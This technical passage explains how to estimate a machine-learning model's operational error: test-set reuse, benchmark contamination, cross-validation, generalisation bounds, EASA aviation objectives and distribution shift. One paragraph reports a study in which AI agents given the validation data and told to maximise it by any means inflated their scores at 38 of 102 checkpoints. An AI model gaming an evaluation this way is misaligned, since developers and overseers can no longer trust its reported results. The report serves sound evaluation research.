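Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set raises reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then picked the best combination once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples.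 The ranking of the models hardly changed, so Fregonara and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to compare models if all of them were tuned on the test set. This conclusion is little help in predicting operational error, which depends on the error rate itself.

### Using the results to decide what to try next

The formula with ln k applies only if the developers could have listed all k models before looking at any validation results. Usually they look at one result and then decide what to try next. Hardt (2015) points out in *The reusable holdout* that a team makes its model depend on the held-out data as soon as it changes the model in response to a score.

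*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier by summing the 500 most strongly correlated, each with the sign of its correlation. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

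The extra 13 points come from adding up many small chance correlations. On the held-out set, each selected attribute has a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the label. Adding up 500 such attributes shifts the total by about 0.34 standard deviations towards the correct label, which makes the classifier right 63% of the time. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the likely error of the estimate below 1.4 points. The analyst had used the held-out set in only two rounds, first to check the attributes and then to test the resulting classifier.

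In the worst case, reusing held-out data distorts the error estimate far more than choosing from a fixed list does. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, consider an analyst who learns the accuracy of k classifiers on n held-out examples, choosing each classifier in the light of earlier results. In a two-class problem, the analyst can then build a classifier whose measured accuracy is wrong by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For a list fixed in advance, the discrepancy is proportional to √(ln k / n). With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these are 32 and 2.6 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. Feldman and colleagues also prove that problems with many classes are more resistant to this overfitting.

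One remedy is to restrict what the analyst learns. In the "reusable holdout" of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, which compares the average score on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If not, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The number of permitted questions can grow exponentially with n, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about n². In the simulation, this method prevented the false 63%, but its settings were less strict than the proof requires.

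In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used a simpler restriction with AI agents that search for better models. After each submission, the agent learned only whether the model had beaten the best so far. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to a seventh improvement. For given training data and random seeds, each sequence leads to one model, so in principle someone could list all 14 million models in advance, and the ln k formula applies again. On 5,000 validation examples, the tolerance grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

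### How much overfitting happens in practice

Years of heavy test-set reuse have caused much less overfitting than the worst case allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform that divides each test set into a public and a private part. During a competition, teams see their scores on the public part and can keep improving their submissions. They see their scores on the private part only at the end, and these determine the winner. Since the split is normally random, a consistent gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting to the public part.

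Some competitions received as many as 35,000 submissions, but any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The large gaps occurred in competitions with very small test sets, data from only a few people or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

The evidence from image benchmarks is less direct, because it comes from new test sets that researchers collected years later. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that all models were less accurate on the new images but stayed in nearly the same order, and that the better models lost less accuracy. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.

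These findings are only partly reassuring for a safety application. An error of one percentage point in the estimate matters little for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, but it could make a detector's true miss rate of 1.2% look like 0.2%, a sixth of the true figure.

The findings also depend on how people normally behave. Bertran and colleagues gave some of their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. When other agents rebuilt the models from short descriptions, without the validation data, these gains disappeared. Developers who let AI agents run their experiments therefore have a particular reason to withhold the final test data from the agents.

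### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Language models can depend on a test set even if nobody tunes them on it, because their training data includes much of the public web, which may contain the test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the benchmark files, blog posts that explain the solutions, practice questions used for fine-tuning, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Developers can search the training data for matching strings of words, but this misses paraphrases.

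Estimates of benchmark contamination vary widely. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding from the report on Meta's Llama 2 model that over 16% of the examples in MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, were contaminated. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) quotes a 2024 estimate of up to 91.8% for popular benchmarks, and reports that contamination has increased over time.

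These percentages don't show how much the scores rose, because a model won't necessarily reproduce an answer from its training data. Suppose a model would get 30% of the questions wrong without contamination. If it answers every contaminated question correctly, 16% contamination would reduce its measured error to 25.2%, and 91.8% contamination would reduce it to 2.5%.

To measure how contamination affects scores, researchers have to contaminate a model on purpose. Muhammed Yusuf Kocyigit and colleagues did this in 2025 with translation models of one billion and eight billion parameters. Adding test sentences and their translations to the training data raised scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The increase was 2.5 times as large for the bigger model. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models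 as well as individual scores.

Testing on more contaminated questions narrows the confidence interval around the error estimate but does not correct the estimate. Developers need questions written after the training data was collected, or questions that have stayed private. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, even private questions can leak, for instance when one model learns from the outputs of another.

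### Cross-validation

Developers can't use the images in the test set for training. Cross-validation lets them use all their data for both training and testing. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into K equal parts and train K models, leaving out a different part each time. They test each model on the part they left out and average the results. They usually then train a final model on all the data, so none of the K tests involved the model they will use.

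The result could estimate either the E_out of the final model or the average E_out over all the models that the same procedure might have produced from other training sets of the same size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in linear regression, cross-validation estimates this average more accurately than it estimates the final model's E_out.

Their theorem covers ordinary least squares with squared error, when the true relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. In that setting, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals (the observed outcomes minus the fitted values), while the fitted model's E_out depends on its coefficients. For given inputs, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent, so the estimate gives no information about whether this particular fit has a higher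 or lower E_out than the average fit to those inputs. The developers would learn just as much about their model by cross-validating a second data set with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes.

The difference between the two errors matters most when the number of coefficients is a substantial fraction of the number of data points. If the number of coefficients stays fixed while the data grows, the difference soon becomes negligible. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, but earlier researchers had also observed that cross-validation only weakly tracks the error of a particular model.

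The usual error bars for cross-validation are too narrow because they treat the results from the K folds as independent. The results are correlated, since each data point is used for both training and testing. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 data points and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. No formula can fully correct this from a single run of cross-validation, because one run can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance by repeating cross-validation within subsets of the data. Its intervals came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples.

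### Splitting scarce data

The first step is to work out how large the test has to be. Suppose the airline wants evidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of signs, and the developers believe the true rate is 0.5%. With 2,000 independent test images, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval is below 1% if the detector misses at most 11 signs. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has about a 70% chance of meeting that limit. With 4,000 images, it can miss up to 27 signs, and the chance rises to about 95%. In the earlier example, each drive around an airport provided about as much information as ten independent images, so matching 4,000 independent images would take roughly 400 drives.

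The developers should put each drive entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If they shuffle individual frames, almost every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training set, which is a form of contamination. To measure how well the detector works at unfamiliar airports, they should assign all the data from each airport to one set or the other. They can choose their settings by cross-validation within the training set, which avoids reserving data for a separate validation set, and keep the test set for one final measurement.

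With only a few hundred data points, a single test set may be too small to give a useful estimate of a model's error. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, found that cross-validation estimated a particular model's error better than that model's own test when the test set was small and the training set large. The reverse was true with a large test set and a small training set. The first result is compatible with the theorem on linear regression, because although cross-validation may not reflect what is special about one model, the average is a better guess than a very noisy measurement if similar training sets produce models with similar errors.

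Pan and colleagues combine the two:

estimate = w × (error on the model's own test set) + (1 − w) × (cross-validation error), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the model's own test result, and τ² is the variance of the true error between models trained on different splits. A noisy test therefore gets less weight. The method was tried on 300 records of hourly bicycle rentals, with another 17,079 records used to find the true error. With 80 records for training and 220 for testing, the true mean squared error was 17,665. The model's own test was off by 2,050 on average, cross-validation by 2,040 and the combination by 1,940. The combination was slightly more accurate, but with so little data it was still off by about 11%.

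After the test, developers may want to retrain the model on all their data, including the test set. The new model will probably be better, but no held-out data remains to check it. In the linear setting, Bates and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty from retraining was too small to matter in practice. But a neural network retrained from a different random starting point may miss different images, and the exact binomial interval applies only to the network that was tested. The developers of the sign detector should therefore deploy the tested network or collect new images to test its replacement.

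## Bounding the error from the training data

Developers can't train on the images they hold out for testing. A bound based on the training error would let them train on all their images, and researchers have been deriving such bounds since Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper. For large neural networks, most of these bounds are too loose to predict an error rate, although they help to explain why the networks work on new data at all.

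### Why Hoeffding's inequality fails on the training error

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality requires the scores to be independent and each to have an expected value of E_out. Scores on the training images are not independent, because replacing one image can change the trained network and therefore its scores on all the other images. Their expected value is also usually below E_out.

Pai nevertheless applies the inequality unchanged to the gap between E_out and the training error. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 26,393 independent samples. Pai proposes using the formula to choose the sizes of both the training and test sets.

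The calculation is correct for the test set but not for the training set, as the memorising program from the first section shows. If it stores 26,393 images that contain a sign, its gap is close to 1 every time, but under the formula a gap above 0.012 should occur in at most one in a thousand samples. Pai cites the union bound alongside Hoeffding's inequality. Applying it would correct the formula by adding a term for the number of models, which Pai's version lacks.

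### Counting the models that training could produce

Suppose that training can return only models from a finite set of K, and that the developers fix this set before they collect the data. The union bound adds up the models' separate chances of a misleading error, as in the earlier choice among k validated networks. The result covers whichever model training returns, so the same formula holds with K in place of k. With probability at least 1 − δ,

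gap ≤ √( [ln K + ln(2/δ)] / (2n) )

K is vastly larger than k, because it counts every network that training could have produced. A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million. With Pai's values of ε and δ, the developers would need 77 billion training images.

The bound is better if the training error is exactly zero. A model with a true error above ε gets n independent images right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than exp(−nε). Adding this up over K models gives

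E_out ≤ [ln K + ln(1/δ)] / n

Without the square root, the requirement falls from 77 billion images to about 1.8 billion.

### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound

The union bound fails if the set of models is infinite. It is also looser than necessary, because it counts two models separately even if they give the same answer on every input that matters. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by counting patterns of answers instead of models. They imagined a second sample of n inputs and used the error on it in place of E_out, which left only 2n inputs to consider. Even an infinite set of yes-or-no models can produce only finitely many patterns of answers on 2n inputs.

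The number of patterns depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models can produce every possible pattern. For example, a straight line can split the three corners of a triangle into two groups in all eight possible ways, but no four points in a plane can be split in all sixteen ways, so straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. If 2n is larger than d, the number of patterns is at most (2en/d)^d. The logarithm of this bound, d × [ln(2n/d) + 1], replaces ln K.

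EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the Concept Paper of 2024, gives the bound as

gap < √( [d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

With one million training examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.23 for a VC dimension of 10,000 and about 0.83 for a VC dimension of one million. Lowering the first bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. The confidence level has little effect on the bound, because ln(1/δ) adds only 4.6 to a numerator of about 53,000.

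EASA's formula gives limits that are slightly too low because it omits the "+ 1" from the logarithm of the number of patterns. A version that Vapnik published in 1995 includes it and has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which changes the two results to 0.25 and 1.30. The correction matters for the memorising program. If the program can store up to one million sign images, its VC dimension is one million. After training on a million images, its gap is close to 1, so 0.83 can't be a valid limit. The limit of 1.30 is valid but vacuous, since no gap in an error rate can exceed 1.

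For typical neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly as large as the number of parameters. Networks often have more parameters than training examples, which makes their VC bounds vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that standard networks can memorise a whole training set in practice, and not just in theory because of their parameter count. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, and replaced the labels with random ones. The networks still learned the assigned label for every training image, but they were wrong on about 90% of new images, the same as guessing among ten labels. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels.

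This is a problem for any bound that depends only on the set of available models and the training inputs, because these were the same for the random and true labels. The gap with random labels was about 0.9, so any such bound, if valid, must be at least that large for the true labels too.

Rademacher complexity measures the ability to fit noise directly. For each training example, toss a coin and let σ_i be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. If m_i is a model's score on example i, the complexity R is the average, over all possible coin tosses, of

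the largest value, over all models in the set, of (1/n) × [σ_1 m_1 + … + σ_n m_n]

For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out ≤ E_in + 2R + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

R improves on the VC bound by depending on the actual data. If the inputs have a simple structure that makes it hard for the models to fit noise, R is small even if the VC dimension is large. But finding the best-fitting model for every set of coin tosses is infeasible for a neural network, so researchers usually substitute an upper limit based on the size of the network's weights. R gives no useful bound for networks that can fit any labels, because such a network can be wrong on exactly the examples with heads and right on the rest, which makes R about 0.5 and the allowance 2R about 1.

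### Giving simple models a larger share of δ

The union bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models. The developers can instead give each model h its own share, δ × P(h), as long as they choose the values P(h) before seeing the data and these add up to at most 1. The same argument then gives, for all models at once,

E_out ≤ E_in + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )

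The number of models no longer appears in the bound, so a huge set doesn't loosen it if training returns a model with a large share. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a fixed method can compress a model to a file of C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C × ln 2 + 2 ln C, and the result is called a compression bound.

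Suppose the sign detector's developers have one million independent training images and choose δ = 0.01. If they can compress the network to 10,000 bits, the allowance is 5.9 percentage points. For an uncompressed network of 32 million bits, it is 333 points. An allowance of one point would require a description of about 270 bits, roughly 33 characters of plain text. If the training error is zero, the bound without the square root applies and gives only 0.7 points for the 10,000-bit network.

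The guarantee covers only the compressed network, which may be much less accurate than the original. Developers who want to use the original have to show separately that the two networks rarely disagree on new inputs.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developers choose a prior distribution π. Training then produces a second distribution ρ, called the posterior, which might consist of the trained parameters with some random noise added. With probability at least 1 − δ,

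average E_out under ρ ≤ average E_in under ρ + √( [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over models drawn from ρ, so it measures how far training has moved ρ from the prior π. If ρ puts all its weight on one model, KL equals ln(1/π(h)), as in the compression bound. If many nearby parameter settings work equally well, ρ can spread over all of them, so the parameters can be specified less precisely and KL is smaller.

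The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to a system that draws a new network from ρ for every input. The sign detector uses one frozen network, whose error could be higher than the average under ρ. Extending the guarantee to that network requires a further argument, which usually loosens the bound.

### Tests on image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained one of the first non-vacuous bounds for a network with far more parameters than training examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). Their network had about 471,000 parameters and was trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They adjusted the posterior to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8% and a KL of 5,144. With these figures, the formula above gives a bound of about 24%,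 and the tighter version they used gave 16.1%. The error on test images was 3.4%. When they trained a similar network on random labels, the bound was above 100%, as expected.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), María Pérez-Ortiz, Omar Rivasplata and colleagues lowered the bound on the full ten-digit task to about 1.5%, for a randomised network with a test error of about 1%. They used part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound, so the second part serves much the same purpose as a held-out set. An ordinary test on 30,000 images of a fixed network with a 1% error has a margin of error of only about 0.1 points. The method's advantage is that the images used to compute the bound can also help to train the network.

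*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, describes cases in which uniform convergence bounds must fail. These bounds, which include the VC and Rademacher bounds, give guarantees that hold for every model in a set on the same sample. The obvious way to tighten them is to shrink the set to only the networks that training returns.

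Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lay on. It classified new points well. They then moved each training point to the corresponding position on the other sphere and switched its label. The network got almost all the moved points wrong, although the moved set was as likely to be drawn as a sample as the original set. A guarantee that holds for every network on every typical sample has to cover this network on the moved set, where its sample error is nearly 100% and its true error is small, so the guarantee must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a similar result for a linear classifier. These are particular examples, so they don't rule out useful bounds on other data.

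A loose bound might still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), using more than 10,000 convolutional networks and over 40 measures of complexity. They varied settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the gap. The best measures included several based on PAC-Bayes ideas, which reflect how far one can disturb the parameters before the training error rises. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. Some were larger for networks with smaller gaps, so developers who chose the network with the lowest value would tend to get one with a larger gap.

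### Bounds for language models

The error of a language model is harder to bound than that of an image classifier, because successive words in a text aren't independent and the usual loss has no maximum. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by treating whole documents as the independent data points. Their loss was the number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word), which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that token. They capped this loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, so that no token had a probability near zero.

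They also needed a model with a very short description. They started from random weights and let training adjust only a small set of numbers, which fixed random matrices converted into changes to the full network. The compressed file had to contain only these numbers, stored with low precision, and a few settings. Their results for GPT-2 small, an architecture with 124 million parameters, show how much this cost:

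| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on next-token error | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound on bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Bits per token on validation text | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |

The bound of 12.12 bits is fairly close to the compressed model's validation loss of 10.53. But the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary model, which people would want to use, was vacuous.

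*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for models used in practice, as large as LLaMA2-70B. The bounds treat each token as a data point, and a training set has far more tokens than documents, so the model needs much less compression. Tokens aren't independent, so the proof uses martingales, which allow each step in a sequence to depend on everything before it. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. The guarantee therefore covers new continuations of passages in the training data, but not new documents. This is much like Efron's in-sample error, which concerns new outcomes at the training inputs.

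Marc Finzi, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues refined this approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) by also accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Their bound has three components: the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss, and the accuracy lost by storing the parameters with fewer bits. When developers increase the size of the model and its training data in the usual proportion, the first component stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound on the gap shrinks.

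These bounds apply to a model's error in predicting the next token of a text, not to its rate of harmful answers. A model can have a low next-token error because it predicts harmful text accurately. Next-token error isn't a good measure of writing quality either, since most sentences have several acceptable continuations. The training text also comes from a different population than the conversations users have with a finished chatbot, and the chatbot has usually had further training.

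In principle, developers could apply a compression bound to a safety metric by scoring the model's answers in a set of independent training conversations. Suppose they fine-tune a chatbot, can describe the changes in 10,000 bits, and find no harmful answers in the training conversations. They would need about seven million conversations to show with 99% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.1%, compared with about 4,600 for a held-out test with no harmful answers.

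### What a loose bound can explain

In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of several of these papers, argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can account for neural networks, although people often cite the random-label experiments as evidence that learning theory can't. These bounds penalise only the complexity of the function a network learned, not the other functions it could have learned. A network can be flexible enough to fit random labels and still tend towards a simple solution when the data allow one. Wilson calls this tendency a soft inductive bias and points out that much simpler models behave in the same way.

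The experiments partly support this view. Dziugaite and Roy's bound was informative for true labels and vacuous for random ones. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which removed much of the structure a model could learn, their bound on next-token error also became vacuous.

Their evidence that larger language models have better bounds is weaker. Increasing the model size from 124 million to 849 million parameters lowered the bound on bits per token only from 12.12 to 12.01, and the bound on next-token error rose from 96.41% to 96.51%. They tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

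An explanation of this kind can be correct without helping to predict the error rate. If the true gap is 0.8 points and the bound is 13 points, the theory may be right about why the gap is small, but the developers can't use 13 points as an allowance for a detector that has to miss fewer than 1% of signs.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" (objective LM-04) and to verify those bounds on the test set (LM-14). It acknowledges that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, but it leaves open the possibility of sharper bounds. Until those are available, applicants can use a bound from the testing phase that doesn't depend on the model's complexity, though this requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

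LM-14 adds little protection against a loose bound, because every possible test result satisfies a vacuous one, such as a predicted error of at most 130%. The objective is useful only if the applicant must also show that the bound is small enough for the system's safety requirements.

These objectives are early guidance, and formal rules are to follow. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it sets out a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. Industry committees have also been writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on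 a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. An applicant should check the final specifications and the final standard before relying on LM-04 or the fallback.

### The MLEAP experiments

To find out whether applicants could meet such objectives, EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. One of its tasks was to find methods for guaranteeing generalisation.

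The team began with Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes. EASA's final report on the project gives bounds for six networks with about 570,000 to 22 million parameters. The metric was the cross-entropy loss, which is 2.3 for a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The bounds computed before training ranged from 1.8 to 62,218. Those computed after training, using the actual weights, ranged from 1.2 to 147. The measured generalisation gap was at most 0.4.

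The team then designed a smaller network, with about 425,000 parameters, to reduce the bounds. One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, but test accuracy also fell, from 91% to 89%. Another bound fell to 0.54, the lowest in the comparison. However, the theorem behind it assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, and a neural network's training loss isn't convex.

The team also added slightly rotated and shifted copies of the training images. Test loss was lowest with 100,000 images in total and rose as they added more copies. A bound that counted every copy as an independent example would have kept falling even as the test loss rose.

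For three aviation tasks, the results depended heavily on the size of the network:

| Task | Parameters | Bounds on the gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft | about 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP Final Report* that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The bounds for the two larger networks satisfied LM-14, but EASA acknowledges in its report on the project that these bounds don't give an acceptable level of assurance.

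Even the success with the collision-avoidance network is limited. The network learned to reproduce a table that gives the cost of each manoeuvre in each situation. The developers already have this table, so they can measure the network's error on every entry without a bound. The bound also applies to the average error in the predicted costs, whereas safety depends on which manoeuvre has the lowest cost. The costs of two manoeuvres can differ by as little as 1%, so a small error can lead to the wrong command.

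The MLEAP team also considered a bound from Kawaguchi and colleagues, of the kind that EASA recommends as a fallback, but rejected it as vacuous. The bound uses held-out data and contains the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The team counted every network that fitted its chosen settings, which made the number effectively infinite. But under the theorem, the candidates can depend on the training data, though not on the held-out data, so the trained network can be the only candidate. The allowance at 95% confidence would then be about 1.2 percentage points for an error metric of 0 or 1 and the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images, even for the network with 22 million parameters, provided the team had not used those images to choose it.

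## Allowing for differences between the sample and real use

Held-out tests and generalisation bounds both concern E_out. Predicting the error in real use also takes the domain gap, the last term of the full estimate:

E_op = E_in + (E_out − E_in) + (E_op − E_out)

More data from the old distribution shrinks only the generalisation gap and gives no information about the domain gap.

### A changed mix of conditions

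Suppose the sign detector misses 0.1% of signs by day and 4% at night, and 5% of the test images were taken at night. The expected error on the test set is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%. An airline then uses the detector through a northern winter, when 40% of the images are taken at night. The error in use is 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 4% = 1.66%, more than five times the test figure, although the detector's error rates by day and at night have not changed.

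Developers who know the new mix can correct for it with importance weighting. They multiply each test score by how much more common its input is in real use than in the test data:

E_op = sum over every possible x of P(x) × w(x) × m(f(x), y), where w(x) = P_op(x) / P(x)

Here P_op(x) is the share of input x in real use. P(x) cancels, which leaves the definition of E_op. In the example, each night image gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each day image a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63.

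The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 10,000 images, only 500 are night scenes, and the weighted estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 or so signs the network misses in those scenes. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. A test of about 1,300 images drawn from the new mix would be just as precise.

Importance weighting also assumes that the error within each condition is the same in use as in the test. For example, the night images in the test may have come from brightly lit airports, while the airline flies to dim ones where the network misses 8% of signs at night. The true error in use is then 3.26%, but the weighted estimate is still 1.66%. Dividing "night" into "brightly lit" and "dim" would solve this, provided the test set has enough images of each.

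The test must also include every condition that occurs in use. If no test image shows snow, P(x) is zero for snowy images and their weight is undefined. The developers can then give only a range for the overall error. If 2% of the images in use show snow and the error on the rest is 1.66%, the overall error is between 1.63%, if the network misses none of the signs in snow, and 3.63%, if it misses all of them.

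Some differences between test and use don't correspond to any condition the developers have listed. To allow for these, they can train a second classifier to distinguish test images from operational images, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a test image a probability q of being operational, that image's weight is q/(1 − q). The method fails if the two sets look so different that the classifier is nearly always right, because almost every test image then has a weight close to zero.

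### Bounds from domain adaptation

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't hold when the test inputs come from one distribution and the operational inputs from another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for this case. For yes-or-no classifiers, it holds for every model h in a set H:

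E_op(h) ≤ E_out(h) + ½d + β

The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between the two settings. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between a pair's rate of disagreement on operational inputs and its rate on inputs from the sampled distribution. The other new term, β, is the lowest value of E_out + E_op that any single model in H can achieve.

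To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves β. On operational inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on operational inputs at a rate at most ½d higher than on the sampled distribution. On the sampled distribution, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most E_out(h) + E_out(h*) of the time. E_op(h) is therefore at most E_out(h) + ½d + E_out(h*) + E_op(h*), where the last two terms sum to β.

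Developers can estimate E_out(h) from an ordinary labelled test, and d without labels, because d depends only on whether models agree. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that finite samples from both settings are enough to estimate d if H has a finite VC dimension. An earlier bound by Ben-David's group used the total variation distance between the two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this distance cannot, in general, be estimated from finite samples.

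But β includes the error of h* in real use, and measuring that requires correct answers from real use. Suppose 3% of images show a sign with a cover over it. The developers labelled these images "sign", but the airline treats a covered sign as out of service and wants "no sign". The images are the same in both settings, so d is zero. Any model's answer for a covered sign is wrong by one of the two standards, so β is at least 3%, and the developers could not detect this from unlabelled images, however many they collected.

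The bound is also loose. In the day and night example, suppose H contains two networks that disagree on exactly the night images. They disagree on 5% of images in the test distribution and 40% in use, so ½d is 35 percentage points. The bound on the error is then at least 35.3%, while the true error is 1.66%. The gap is this large because d doesn't depend on how well the detector works at night, so the bound must also hold for a model that fails on every extra night image.

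Before release, there may be no operational inputs from which to estimate d. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists as an open research question whether engineers could bound the distribution shift a system will meet by analysing its task in advance.

### Measured drops on new test sets

Recht and colleagues' new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show how large a domain gap can be even when people try to avoid one. They took images from the same sources as the original sets and followed the original labelling instructions. The best CIFAR-10 model's error still rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, and the best ImageNet model's error rose from 17% to 28%.

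Overfitting to the old test sets is an unlikely cause, as explained earlier, and chance could account for only about one percentage point on the new ImageNet set. The remaining explanation is a difference between the distributions. Recht and colleagues reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. Small decisions about which images to accept had therefore changed the error by more than ten percentage points.

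The old and new errors were closely related. For CIFAR-10, their fitted line amounts to

new error ≈ 3.7 percentage points + 1.69 × old error

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar straight-line relationships for other changes of distribution, including in satellite images and photographs of wildlife. The relationships held across model types, training settings and amounts of training data. If developers have labelled data from real use for several older models, they can fit such a line and use it to predict a new model's operational error from its held-out error.

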